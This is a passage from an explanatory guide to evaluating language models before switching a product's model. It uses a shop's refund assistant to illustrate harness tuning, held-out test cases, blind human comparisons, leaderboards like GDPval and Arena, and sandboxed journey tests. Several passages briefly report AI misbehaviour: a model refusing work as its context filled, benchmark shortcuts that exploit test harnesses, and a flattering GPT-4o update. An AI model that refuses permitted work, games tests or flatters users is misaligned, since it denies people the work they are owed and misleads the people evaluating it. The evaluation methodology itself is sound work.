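One of the prompts extracts filters, such as "after 2009", from a user's question. The old version had a few short instructions and some examples. The new one gives the exact output format, requires the model to infer columns the user didn't name, and specifies an empty list when there are no filters. The empty list is useful because GPT-4.5-preview had sometimes returned messages like "could not find", which a parser can't interpret. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every regression test.

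Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and the company says a migration takes a couple of weeks with this procedure, though some of the saving may come from experience. Tursio rewrote the prompts until the tests passed, so the 100% result shows that the team fixed the failures it knew about, but not how often the product would fail on new questions.

### How Cursor fits its harness to each model

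Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several providers, changes much more than the prompts for each model. Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* that OpenAI trains its models to edit files by writing a patch, a list of the lines to change, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one piece of text with another. Both companies' models can use either method, but they make more mistakes and use more reasoning tokens with the unfamiliar one. Cursor therefore gives each model the editing tool it was trained to use. A comparison that made both companies' models write patches would favour OpenAI's.

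Cursor also writes different prompts for different providers and for different versions of the same model. Its engineers find that OpenAI's models follow instructions more literally, while Claude handles imprecise ones better. When they get early access to a new model, they start from the harness of the most similar model they already support. They run automated tests to find where the new model goes wrong, ask colleagues to use it, change the harness and repeat, often for weeks.

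Some problems occur in only one model. One model began to refuse work as its context window (the text it can take in at once) filled up, on the grounds that the task seemed too big. The engineers called this "context anxiety" and reduced it by changing the prompt. A test of short tasks would not have revealed the problem.

Heule and Katz don't report how much the tuning improves results, and Cursor has a commercial interest in making its harness look valuable. Other companies have had similar experiences, though. According to Microsoft, after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, developers complained that it put curly quotes in code, rewrote whole files to fix one line and deleted comments. Some coding tools had less trouble than others, depending on the instructions and context they gave the model.

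A harness can also stop working with a new model. Suppose the shop's harness adds the refund tool only after the customer has proved their identity, and sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, as Anthropic advises. With Claude Fable 5.2, the first request after the tool is added fails because the list of tools has changed during the conversation. The shop could instead offer the tool from the start and have its own code block refunds to unverified customers, which is also safer.

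### Keep some cases out of the tuning

If a team tunes a prompt on its test cases, the score on those cases is no longer a fair estimate of how well the product will do. The prompt may fit details of those cases. Even if it doesn't, the team will tend to pick a version that scored high partly by chance.

Suppose the shop tries ten versions on 50 cases, and each version's long-run success rate is 80%. Each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 points. If the scores were independent, the best of the ten would average roughly 89%, about 1.54 standard errors too high. The real inflation is smaller because the versions tend to fail on the same hard cases, but it grows with the number of versions the shop tries.

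The remedy is to hold some cases back until the tuning is over. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents revise a harness for command-line tasks. When they used the same tasks for revision and testing, scores rose by 3.1, 2.7 and 0.5 points for the three models. When they used 45 tasks for revision, 10 to choose the best version and 34 new ones for the test, scores changed by +1.2, 0 and −1.4 points. One task in 34 is worth almost three points, so the second set of results is consistent with no improvement.

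Tuning can still produce real gains. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a tuned prompt raised the score from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 held-back tasks, none of which shared a topic with the tuning tasks. The gain was smaller than on the 24 tasks used to choose the prompt. A set that small can also hide a difference between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 examples right but scored more than eight points apart on 120 held-back examples. Verint's automatically rewritten prompts improved results on its own test set but not on a public one.

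With 200 refund cases, the shop could use 60 for tuning, 40 to choose between versions and 100 for the final comparison. Near-copies of a case belong in the same group. The final 100 should also exclude cases used during the year of editing the incumbent's prompt, since those would favor the incumbent. Recent conversations are the best source.

Held-back cases can share a flaw with the rest. *Bad Genius* (2026) describes shortcuts that keep working on new tasks from the same benchmark because they exploit the way the benchmark runs its tests. If every order in the shop's test system contained a single item, a prompt that always refunded the whole order would pass all 200 cases but overpay real customers who returned one item out of three. The shop should vary the test system as well as the conversations.

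The team should run the final cases once, after it has chosen a version. If the team edits the prompt because the candidate failed some of them, those cases become tuning cases, and the next check needs new ones. The shop has 500 refund conversations a week, so it can collect another 100 in a couple of days, though someone still has to decide the right outcome for each.

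## Side-by-side comparison by human raters

After tuning, the shop has two working versions of its refund assistant and wants to know which one explains a refusal more kindly. In a side-by-side comparison, raters choose between the two versions' answers without knowing which version wrote which, and the shop counts their choices. Many teams instead type in a few prompts and go with whichever model feels better, which Wiltberger (2025) calls "vibe testing" in *Stop “vibe testing” your LLMs. It's time for real evals*.

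### The protocol

1. Sample inputs from real use, one segment at a time. The shop sorts recent conversations into refunds, delivery questions and so on, then draws at random within each group. Google Cloud has an evaluation service that can sample straight from a product's logs. Small but important segments need more than their share. Refunds are 5% of the shop's conversations, so a simple random sample of 400 would contain only about 20. The shop should leave out any conversation it used for tuning.

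2. Generate both answers through the product. Each model gets the same conversation up to that point and runs in the harness it would have after release. Raters should see the reply as a customer would. If the chat window shows stray asterisks where the model meant bold type, the raters should see them too.

3. Hide the model names. This is harder than it sounds, as OpenAI found with GDPval, its comparison of models with human professionals. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, removed the names from files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. They left the style alone because it was part of what the graders were judging. The shop can at least exclude the people who tuned the prompts, who would recognise the candidate most easily.

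4. Randomise which answer appears on the left. Some raters lean towards the first answer they read, and if that is always the candidate's, the habit looks like a preference for the candidate. A few pairs in which the incumbent wrote both answers will show how strong the habit is.

5. Choose the raters. Customers know whether a reply would have satisfied them, but not whether it follows the shop's policy. Experienced support staff can judge both, so they suit the refund assistant best. A product that drafts contracts needs lawyers, who cost more.

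6. Write the question. "Which is better?" leaves each rater to decide what "better" means. "Which reply should we have sent, given the order record and our refund policy?" is clearer, but raters then need the record and the policy on their screens. They should also give a short reason. From the GDPval graders' reasons, Patwardhan and colleagues learned that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting.

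7. Allow ties. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, has one button for a tie and another for "both are bad". The shop should copy this, because two bad replies point to a problem that neither model solves.

8. Give some pairs to two raters, who work separately, to find out how often they agree. For the shop, 80 of the 400 would do.

The shop should also fix the number of pairs before it starts. If it keeps checking the score and stops when the candidate is ahead, it will sometimes conclude that the candidate is better when it isn't.

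### What 400 pairs can show

Suppose the raters prefer the candidate in 196 of the 400 pairs, prefer the incumbent in 164, and call the other 40 ties. Excluding ties, the candidate's win rate is 196/360, or 54.4%. The standard error is √(0.544 × 0.456 / 360), or 2.6 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the win rate, from about 49% to 60%. The interval includes 50%, so the raters may have no real preference.

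To find out how many pairs it needs, the shop has to decide how small a preference it wants to detect. If the true win rate is *p*, the number of decided pairs is roughly

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no preference. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning that it will detect a true preference of that size four times out of five. For a true win rate of 55%, the formula gives (0.98 + 0.418)² / 0.0025, or about 780 comparisons.

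| True win rate | Decided pairs needed | Total pairs if 10% are ties |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 5,400 |
| 55% | 780 | 870 |
| 60% | 190 | 215 |
| 70% | 47 | 52 |

With its 360 decided pairs, the shop had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a true 55% preference. At the reviewing speeds estimated on hamel.dev, one person would need between 17 and 44 hours to review 870 pairs. Detecting a 52% preference would take more than a hundred hours even at the faster speed, and few products would benefit enough to justify that.

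The shop may not need so many. If it is switching to save money, or because the current model will soon be unavailable, it only has to know that the candidate's replies are not noticeably worse. The lower end of the candidate's interval is already 49%, so it is unlikely to lose by much overall.

These calculations treat the pairs as independent. If the 400 pairs came from 100 conversations, or one person rated most of them, the true uncertainty would be larger.

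The same results can look better or worse depending on how ties are counted. The candidate won 49% of all 400 pairs, won 54.4% of the pairs that weren't ties, and won or tied 59% of all pairs. Epoch AI lists both a win rate and a wins-plus-ties rate for GDPval. When some pairs are tied, two equally good models would each score above 50% on wins plus ties, so 50% on that measure doesn't indicate equality.

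### How often raters agree

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 for the model, 0 for the human professional and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement on a pair is 1 minus the difference between the two raters' scores. Suppose the shop's 80 double-rated pairs produced the same verdict 50 times, one tie and one preference 18 times, and opposite preferences 12 times. Agreement is then (50 + 18 × 0.5) / 80, or about 74%, compared with 70.8% for the GDPval experts and an expected 50% for two raters who decide by coin toss.

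Disagreement between raters makes a real difference between models look smaller. Suppose one reply in every pair is better, and each rater independently spots it with probability *q*. Two raters then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which matches the GDPval figure when *q* is about 0.82. If the candidate wrote the better reply in 60% of pairs, these raters would choose it in only about 56% (0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.18). The shop would then need about 480 decided pairs, instead of 190, to detect the difference. This calculation is simplified, since some pairs have no better reply and taste explains part of the disagreement. Still, spending an hour making the instructions clearer may help more than rating another hundred pairs.

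### An overall win with a loss inside it

The shop took 100 of its 400 pairs from refund conversations. When it splits the results, the two groups point in opposite directions.

| Segment | Candidate preferred | Incumbent preferred | Ties | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 32 | 58 | 10 | 35.6% | 26–45% |
| Everything else | 164 | 106 | 30 | 60.7% | 55–67% |
| All pairs | 196 | 164 | 40 | 54.4% | 49–60% |

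The raters clearly prefer the candidate for most questions but the incumbent for refunds. The overall figure doesn't show this difference, and it depends on how many refund conversations the shop included. Weighted by real traffic, with refunds at 5%, the candidate's win rate is 0.05 × 35.6 + 0.95 × 60.7, or 59.4%. That is a fair estimate of how often raters would prefer the candidate across all conversations, but it makes the refund problem even easier to miss.

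If the shop had drawn its 400 conversations at random, it would have had about 18 decided refund pairs. A win rate of 36% on 18 pairs has an interval of roughly 13% to 58%, so the loss could have been due to chance.

The next step is to read the reasons the raters gave in those 58 pairs. They may have disliked the candidate's tone, which the shop can probably fix with a line in the prompt. A wrong refund limit would be much more serious. The shop should choose its segments before it sees the results, because anyone who divides the data in enough ways will eventually find a loss by chance.

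GDPval's results also vary by sector. The strongest models came close to the human professionals in government, retail and wholesale tasks, but every model did badly in some other sectors.

### Ranking more than two models

Suppose the shop has two candidates, A and B, and compares each with the incumbent and with each other. The usual way to turn the results into one ranking is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives every model a positive strength *s*. The probability that raters prefer model *i* to model *j* is

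P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the shop can set the incumbent's strength to 1. A program then finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. With those strengths, each contestant's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

| Comparison (100 decided pairs each) | Actual wins | Fitted wins |
|---|---|---|
| A over incumbent | 60 | 57.7 |
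| B over incumbent | 58 | 60.3 |
| B over A | 55 | 52.7 |

The fitted strengths are 1.36 for A and 1.52 for B, relative to 1 for the incumbent. For example, B should beat the incumbent in 1.52 / (1.52 + 1), or about 60%, of pairs. As a check on the fit for A, its actual wins over the incumbent and B total 60 + 45 = 105, and its fitted wins total 57.7 + 47.3 = 105.

B ranks first because it beat A in their direct comparison, even though A did slightly better against the incumbent. But each row has a standard error of about five points, so the shop has no good reason yet to prefer B to A.

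Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to the Elo scale from chess. A model with strength s has a rating of 400 × log₁₀(s) plus a constant, so A would be 54 points above the incumbent and B would be 73 points above it. A 100-point lead means raters prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead means they prefer it 51.4% of the time.

The formula gives each model a single strength, so it can't represent a candidate that is best at delivery questions and worst at refunds. The shop would have to fit the formula separately for each segment.

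### GDPval and comparison by experts

For GDPval, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a sales forecast or a legal memo. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the published comparison uses 220 of them. A grader from the same occupation reads the request and any reference files, then ranks unlabelled pieces of work by a person and by models.

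Each model did every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. That makes nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model took the equivalent of about a year of full-time work for one person. Few product teams could do this for every new candidate, but a team could do it for 30 or 40 of its most valuable tasks.

In the first results, from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ranked highest, with work rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The result is easier to trust because OpenAI had an interest in a different winner. But Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through its consumer app so that it could use the app's file-creation features, while they gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code. A team that uses a model without these tools might get a different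 ranking.

Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives wins-or-ties scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before relying on such a score, a team should find out whether human experts or GDPval's automated grader produced it. In the original study, the automated grader agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, and did worse on OpenAI's stronger models.

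By July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) was reporting ratings from GDPval-AA, a version that Artificial Analysis runs in its own harness. It rates models on an Elo scale, using blind comparisons of their work with each other's. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* had these models at the top:

| Model, at its highest reasoning effort where it has several | Rating | 95% interval |
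|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 | ±23 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 | ±27 |

The top three models' ratings are too close to rank them. Even if the ratings were exact, graders would prefer Opus 5.5 to Kimi K3.1 Pro only 51.4% of the time. Ratings from before September may not be comparable with these, because Artificial Analysis (2026) re-anchored the scale that month.

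There is also some early evidence on whether GDPval predicts how much people use a model. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compares GPT-5.6's gains on GDPval with the growth in business customers' use of frontier models. Use tended to grow faster in departments whose kind of work showed larger gains on the benchmark, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). This correlation accounts for about 12% of the variation in growth. With only 19 departments, it could be chance, since a rough 95% interval runs from −0.14 to 0.69.

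### When raters prefer the worse answer

A rater can be influenced by things that matter little to the product, such as formatting. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on spreadsheets, slides and other formatted files, while GPT-5 did best on plain text and was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The graders had good reason to consider a slide's layout, since a client would too. But a team whose product returns only numbers would be better off with GPT-5, even though it came second overall.

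Patwardhan and colleagues also showed how much presentation can affect scores. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. The researchers then prompted the model to look at its files before submitting them, avoid unusual characters and check its work. The black squares disappeared, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of the gain may have come from better content, because the prompt also covered correctness. Even so, an easily fixed formatting fault can lower a model's win rate as much as a real difference in ability.

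Length also commonly influences raters, since a longer reply can look more thorough even if the extra sentences add nothing. But experts don't always prefer longer replies, as the prompt that helped GPT-5 also limited its covering message to four sentences. The shop can check for a length effect by splitting its 360 decided pairs by which reply was longer.

| | Decided pairs | Candidate preferred | Win rate |
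|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's reply longer | 270 | 160 | 59.3% |
| Candidate's reply shorter | 90 | 36 | 40.0% |
| Total | 360 | 196 | 54.4% |

In this example, the raters tend to choose the longer reply regardless of which model wrote it, which helps the candidate because it usually writes more. If each model wrote the longer reply half the time, the candidate would lose its lead, with a win rate of about 49.6%.

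The same correction works in the Bradley-Terry model. The shop adds a term for length to the log-odds of a win:

log(P / (1 − P)) = log(s_i) − log(s_j) + c × (difference in length)

The program estimates *c* along with the strengths, and the shop then ranks the models as if the difference in length were zero. The shop can add terms for headings, lists or bold text in the same way. OpenAI uses a related correction to report length-adjusted scores on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical conversations.

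Correcting for length can remove real differences in quality. If the candidate's replies are longer because they include the return address that the incumbent omits, the extra length is useful. It is safer to prompt both models for replies of a similar length and repeat the comparison.

Raters may favour a confident tone, which is hard to measure. "Your money will arrive on Tuesday" is more pleasant to read than "Refunds usually take three to five working days", but the shop can't promise Tuesday. Raters may also favour a reply that agrees with the customer. A rater playing a customer who believes the kettle arrived broken will probably prefer the assistant that accepts this claim. OpenAI had this problem in 2025, when users at first preferred a flattering update to GPT-4o.

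Raters can't detect some mistakes from the reply alone. If the assistant writes that an order is still within the return period, a rater needs the delivery date to know whether that is true. The best remedy is to have one person first check each reply against the order record and the policy and mark it right or wrong. The raters then compare only pairs in which both replies are right. When just one reply is right, it wins automatically. This takes longer, but it prevents a wrong reply from winning because raters like how it is written.

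The fact check may also explain the candidate's loss on refunds. If the incumbent sometimes grants refunds after the 30-day limit and the raters didn't check the dates, some of its 58 wins may be errors.

### Raters become harder to please

People's standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes that visitors to Chatbot Arena cast between May 2023 and August 2024. The study used only pairs of models that had not changed during that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

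Newer visitors were stricter from their first recorded vote, but individual visitors also became stricter over time. Harder questions don't fully explain the rise, which persisted on easy English prompts and after the researchers controlled for the content of the questions.

Visitors' choices between the two models were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decided votes showed no trend at all.

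If the shop's customers gave the incumbent 4.4 stars last year and give the candidate 4.2 this year, the candidate may still be the better model, because ratings can drift over time. The shop should have the same raters judge both models in the same week. If it also wants to know whether replies are good enough in absolute terms, it can keep a few old pairs and have people rate them again each time. Chen and colleagues found that estimating the general shift in ratings from other models' pairs reduced the drift from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

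### Public preference leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, publishes a leaderboard based on its visitors' votes. Visitors write their own prompts, compare two anonymous answers, and learn the models' names only after voting. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) analysed the site's first 240,000 votes in *Chatbot Arena* and found that ordinary visitors' choices agreed well with experts'. The leaderboard is free to use and includes far more models than a team could compare itself.

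In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million comparisons of 243 models and argued that the rankings were less fair than they looked. Their main complaint was that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. They also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, and that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 models, although its official list of retired models included only 47.

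Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena had its reputation to defend. But much of the argument is about numbers that an outsider can check.

Arena replied that any company could test as many versions as the site had capacity for, under a policy it published in March 2024. It also said that private testing helps less than the paper claims. According to Arena, the paper's estimated boost of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena put the real boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks as new votes come in.

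The size of the effect depends mostly on how precisely Arena measures each version. One disputed score was 1069 with an interval of ±27, which implies a standard error of about 14. If a company tested 27 identical versions that precisely, the best score would on average be about two standard errors, or 28 points, too high. That is well below 100, and new votes would correct it over time. But even 11 points can change the order at the top of a leaderboard where the leading models are about 10 points apart.

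Arena also disputed the share of open models, saying that the paper put them at 8.8% of the leaderboard when the true share was 40.9%. The paper's own figures explain most of the difference. Fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data, and models whose weights anyone can download received another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

For product teams, it matters more whether companies can train models to do well on Arena in particular. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge. The objection is fair, and the experiment doesn't show how many points a model would gain on the leaderboard itself, but it does show that training on questions like Arena's can make a model much better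 at them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that models may fit the formats and subjects popular on the site, which doesn't help a refund assistant.

In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly and, if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, to label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. It did not accept the paper's first recommendation, that it publish the score of every private version, and repeated its policy of publishing results only for publicly available models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta in the abstract of its conference version, which attributes the 27 private versions to "one provider".

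A team can still use the leaderboard to find models worth testing. It should ignore score gaps smaller than the published confidence intervals and wait until a model has received a few thousand votes after its release. It should also check that the model on the leaderboard is the one it can pay to use, because Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the two are the same.

### What a pair of answers leaves out

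Comparing single replies works poorly for long conversations. Suppose a customer writes "kettle broke, want money back". The incumbent asks for the order number and the candidate asks for a photo. In the recorded conversation, the customer then gave an order number, which makes no sense as a reply to the candidate. The shop can compare the two models' replies at any one point in the recording, but it can't see how each model would have handled the rest of the conversation. A model that starts well but forgets the order number ten messages later would still be rated well.

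GDPval has a similar gap, because its tasks give the model everything it needs in one detailed request. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average and left the model to work out the missing context, GPT-5 did worse.

Win rates also count every loss equally. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. The experts most often rated it acceptable but not as good. They rated about 29% of the losing work as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. A model could improve its win rate by writing better ordinary replies while its rare catastrophic ones became more common.

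Those disasters may not appear in the sample. If the candidate refunds an unverified customer once in every 1,000 conversations, there is about a 67% chance that 400 pairs contain no example. If one appears, it counts as just one of the 164 losses.

For the refund assistant, the most important limitation is that raters judge only what the model wrote. If both replies say a refund was issued, raters may prefer the warmer one even though only the other model called the refund tool. The shop could show raters a log of each model's tool calls, but people reading hundreds of logs will miss things, so the shop also needs to check the final state of the order database.

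## Building automated tests from critical user journeys

The shop can turn the refund conversation into a journey test that checks its order database automatically. First it has to decide which journeys need tests and what counts as success in each.

### Where the term comes from

Engineers and designers at Google use the term *critical user journey*. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a guide for engineers who keep online services running, gives the examples of finding a product in an online shop, putting it in the cart and paying for it.

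Engineers needed the idea of critical user journeys because server metrics can hide what happens to users. *Product-Focused Reliability for SRE* (Crous, Roth and Hurd) gives the example of a database that completes 98% of its writes. The 2% that fail could include every attempt to save an email draft. A chatbot's average score can hide failed refunds in the same way.

Designers use the term "critical user journey" (CUJ) to keep teams focused on what people want from a product. Mind the Product's *Unlocking the secrets of UX by Javier Andrés Bargas-Avila* (2024) summarises a talk by a Google design director, who breaks a journey into a user, a goal and the tasks that lead to it. He recommends five to seven journeys per product and suggests using them to judge whether a product is ready to launch. Google's *CUJs and use cases* tells designers to write the journeys early and reuse them later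 to test accessibility.

The goal should describe what the user wants without mentioning any feature, such as "get my money back for a broken kettle" rather than "use the refund tool". A test built on a goal like this can stay the same when the shop changes its model, prompts or refund tool.

### Choosing the journeys

A journey deserves a test if many people take it, if a failure would do serious harm, or if it has gone wrong before.

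The shop can estimate frequency by sorting a few hundred recent conversations by what the customer wanted. To judge harm, it should look at each step as well as the whole journey. In Crous and colleagues' example of an email service, writing and sending a message is critical, but checking its spelling is not. In a refund, the identity check matters far more than the greeting.

Support tickets, complaints and refunds that staff had to reverse show what has gone wrong before. Google advises engineers to compare past outages and jumps in support tickets with what their measurements showed at the time. In its example, customers raised 40 tickets on a day when measured reliability did not fall. The shop can similarly check, for each incident in the past year, whether any of its tests would have failed. It needs another test for any incident where none would have.

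The shop's list might look like this:

| Journey | Conversations a week | A serious failure | Incidents last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out when an order will arrive | 6,000 | The customer gets the wrong date | 3 |
| Reach a member of staff | 900 | The customer can't get past the assistant | 4 |
| Get a refund of up to $100 | 400 | The assistant announces a refund but no money moves | 6 |
| Get a refund above $100 | 80 | The assistant pays it without asking staff | 1 |
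| Try to get a refund on someone else's order | 20 | The assistant pays it | 0 |

The last row describes something the shop wants to prevent. It is the rarest journey and has never caused an incident, so a ranking by frequency or past incidents would leave it out, even though it could cost the shop the most.

Google Cloud recommends that product managers, developers and reliability engineers write the journeys down together. The shop should also include someone who handles refunds every day, because that person knows the exceptions that aren't in the written policy.

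### From a refund request to a test

The table sets out one test for the third journey.

| Part of the test | Contents |
|---|---|
| Starting data | Order 1042: a kettle for $45 and a toaster for $30, delivered 12 days ago and paid for by card |
| User messages | "kettle broke, want money back", then the order number and postcode if the assistant asks |
| Tools | The product's four tools, connected to a copy of the order system and a fake payment service |
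| Expected end state | One refund of $45 to the original card, and no change to the toaster |
| Forbidden actions | A refund before the identity check, any refund above $100, or another customer's details in a reply |
| Format rules | The harness can read every tool call, and the customer sees no stray markup |
| Limits | Eight tool calls, ten seconds per reply and five cents for the conversation |

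The starting data includes a toaster to catch an assistant that refunds the whole order instead of just the kettle. The team has to set the delivery date relative to the day the test runs. With a fixed date, the kettle will pass the 30-day refund limit within three weeks, and the test will then fail any assistant that correctly refuses the refund.

The tools run in a *sandbox*, a copy of the system in which actions have no effect outside. They need the same names, descriptions and error messages as the real tools, because changing any of these may change how the model behaves. Each run also needs a fresh copy of the data. Otherwise, if the first run refunds the kettle, the second starts with the refund already issued.

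A test should check the end state of the journey. Crous and colleagues describe a user who asks a system to generate a report. The request succeeds as soon as the report joins a queue, but the system may never produce it. A refund tool can likewise return "accepted" before the payment fails, so the test should check the payment service's records. It should also compare the whole order record before and after the run to catch changes that nobody thought to forbid. It doesn't matter whether the assistant asked for the postcode or the order number first.

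The end state alone doesn't reveal every forbidden action. An assistant that sends money before checking the customer's identity leaves the same records as one that checks first, so the test also has to examine the log of tool calls.

The team should record runs that exceed a limit separately from runs that produce a wrong result. A candidate that would have issued the right refund but ran too slowly has a different problem from one that issued the wrong refund, and the shop may decide to raise the limit.

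The shop can make more cases by changing one fact at a time:

- The kettle arrived 31 days ago, so the assistant should refuse.
- The kettle cost $140, so the assistant should pass the request to staff.
- The customer gives the wrong postcode, so no money should move.
- Staff refunded the kettle yesterday, so the assistant should explain this and not pay again.
- The kettle arrived 45 days ago and the customer describes losing a job, so the assistant should refuse kindly.

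Several of these tests require the assistant to refuse. Without them, an assistant that refunded everyone would score well. According to samsen-knowledge's *Agent evaluation uses three grader types*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents recommends balancing tests where the agent should act with tests where it shouldn't, and having a known correct solution for each task.

Before using a test, the team should run it with two scripts in place of the model. A script that takes the correct steps should pass, and a script that does nothing should fail. In refusal cases, nothing in the database is supposed to change, so the script that does nothing will pass the database check. Those tests also need to check what the assistant wrote.

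### Simulated users

If a test uses a fixed list of customer messages, the next message may not fit what the model has just asked. The recorded conversations in the side-by-side comparison have the same problem.

A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the customer. It receives private instructions about what it wants, what it knows and when to stop. For the kettle test, it could be told that it wants its money back, has no photo, and should give order number 1042 only if asked. It could also be told to write short messages without capitals and to leave once it gets a refund or is refused twice. It can then answer whatever the assistant asks. The τ-Bench tests work this way.

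A mistake by the simulated user can make the assistant look worse than it is. For example, if the simulated user invents an order number, the assistant can't find the order and fails the test. The team should use code to check the facts the simulated user gave, and rerun any conversation where one was wrong. It should also use the same simulated user for the incumbent and the candidate.

Even without such mistakes, simulated customers don't behave quite like real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-Bench's retail tasks, which are close to the refund assistant's work. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Agents did worse with simulated customers than with real people on hard tasks, and better on moderately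 difficult ones. The simulated customers were the least accurate stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

Many pairs of candidate models differ by less than nine points, so the shop shouldn't treat an 85% pass rate with simulated customers as a forecast for real ones. Comparing two models is safer because both face the same simulated customers, but the comparison can still mislead if one model copes better with vague or impatient people. The shop can take opening messages from real conversations and give its simulated customers different ways of writing. It can also ask ten colleagues to play a few of the same customers and check whether the two models rank in the same order.

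### Which checks need a model or a person

| Question | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|
| Did exactly one refund of $45 go to the right card? | Code |
| Did the identity check come before the refund? | Code |
| Could the harness read every tool call? | Code |
| Does the refusal give the right reason? | Model grader |
| Does the reply promise a date the shop can't guarantee? | Model grader |
| Was it sensible to pass an unclear case to staff? | Person |
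| Does the model grader still mark correctly? | Person |

tianpan.co (2026) recommends the same division. If code can answer a question, a model grader only adds cost and a new source of error.

A model grader does better with a narrow question and the facts it needs. If asked "How helpful is this reply, from 1 to 10?", the grader has to decide what counts as helpful. The shop could instead provide the delivery date and the policy, and ask whether the reply tells the customer that the 30-day limit has passed. If the grader is allowed to answer "can't tell", those answers will also show which cases a person needs to read.

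People should also read *transcripts*, the full records of what a model did in a run, when a score is surprising. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how an Anthropic engineer named Buleandra got test results in which a newer model seemed much better than an older one. He was about to send them to the company's researchers when he opened the transcripts. The newer model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the test harness. After he fixed the fault, much of the improvement disappeared.

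A surprisingly high score is sometimes real. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that engineers at Cursor, the coding tool, suspected cheating when Claude Fable 5 did unusually well on their hardest tasks, but the transcripts showed the model solving problems that earlier models had not. Anthropic published the story to promote the model, but checking the transcripts was still the right response.

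### Ranking failures

In a plain pass rate, a clumsy apology counts the same as a refund to a thief. Reliability engineers avoid this by grading the severity of failures in advance. In the email example, Crous and colleagues rate any disruption to sending or receiving mail as major, and disruption to extras such as the spelling check as medium at most. The shop can use a similar scale.

| Level | Examples | Effect |
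|---|---|---|
| Blocking | A refund without an identity check; a refund above $100; "I've refunded your order" when no money moved | One confirmed case stops the release |
| Major | A valid refund refused; the wrong item refunded; no way to reach staff | Stops the release if the candidate does this more often than the incumbent |
| Minor | A needless question; an awkward tone; a stray asterisk | Helps to choose between acceptable candidates |

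Suppose the current model passes 88 of the 100 final refund cases and the candidate passes 94. One of the candidate's six failures is a refund to someone who gave the wrong postcode. That failure stops the release, even though the candidate has the better score. If the shop used a weighted average instead, a big enough improvement in tone could offset the failure.

Someone should read the transcript before the shop stops the release, in case the test is wrong. If the failure is real, the shop can still try to make the candidate model usable by having the harness code block refunds to unverified customers, then testing again on new cases. If the current model fails in the same way, the shop should fix that fault in its live product first.

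The team should agree on the blocking list before it sees any results, because people who have spent three weeks tuning a candidate will find it easy to argue that its one bad refund was a special case. The list should also be short. If it has 40 items, no model will pass, and the team will start to make exceptions.

### GitHub: planted faults

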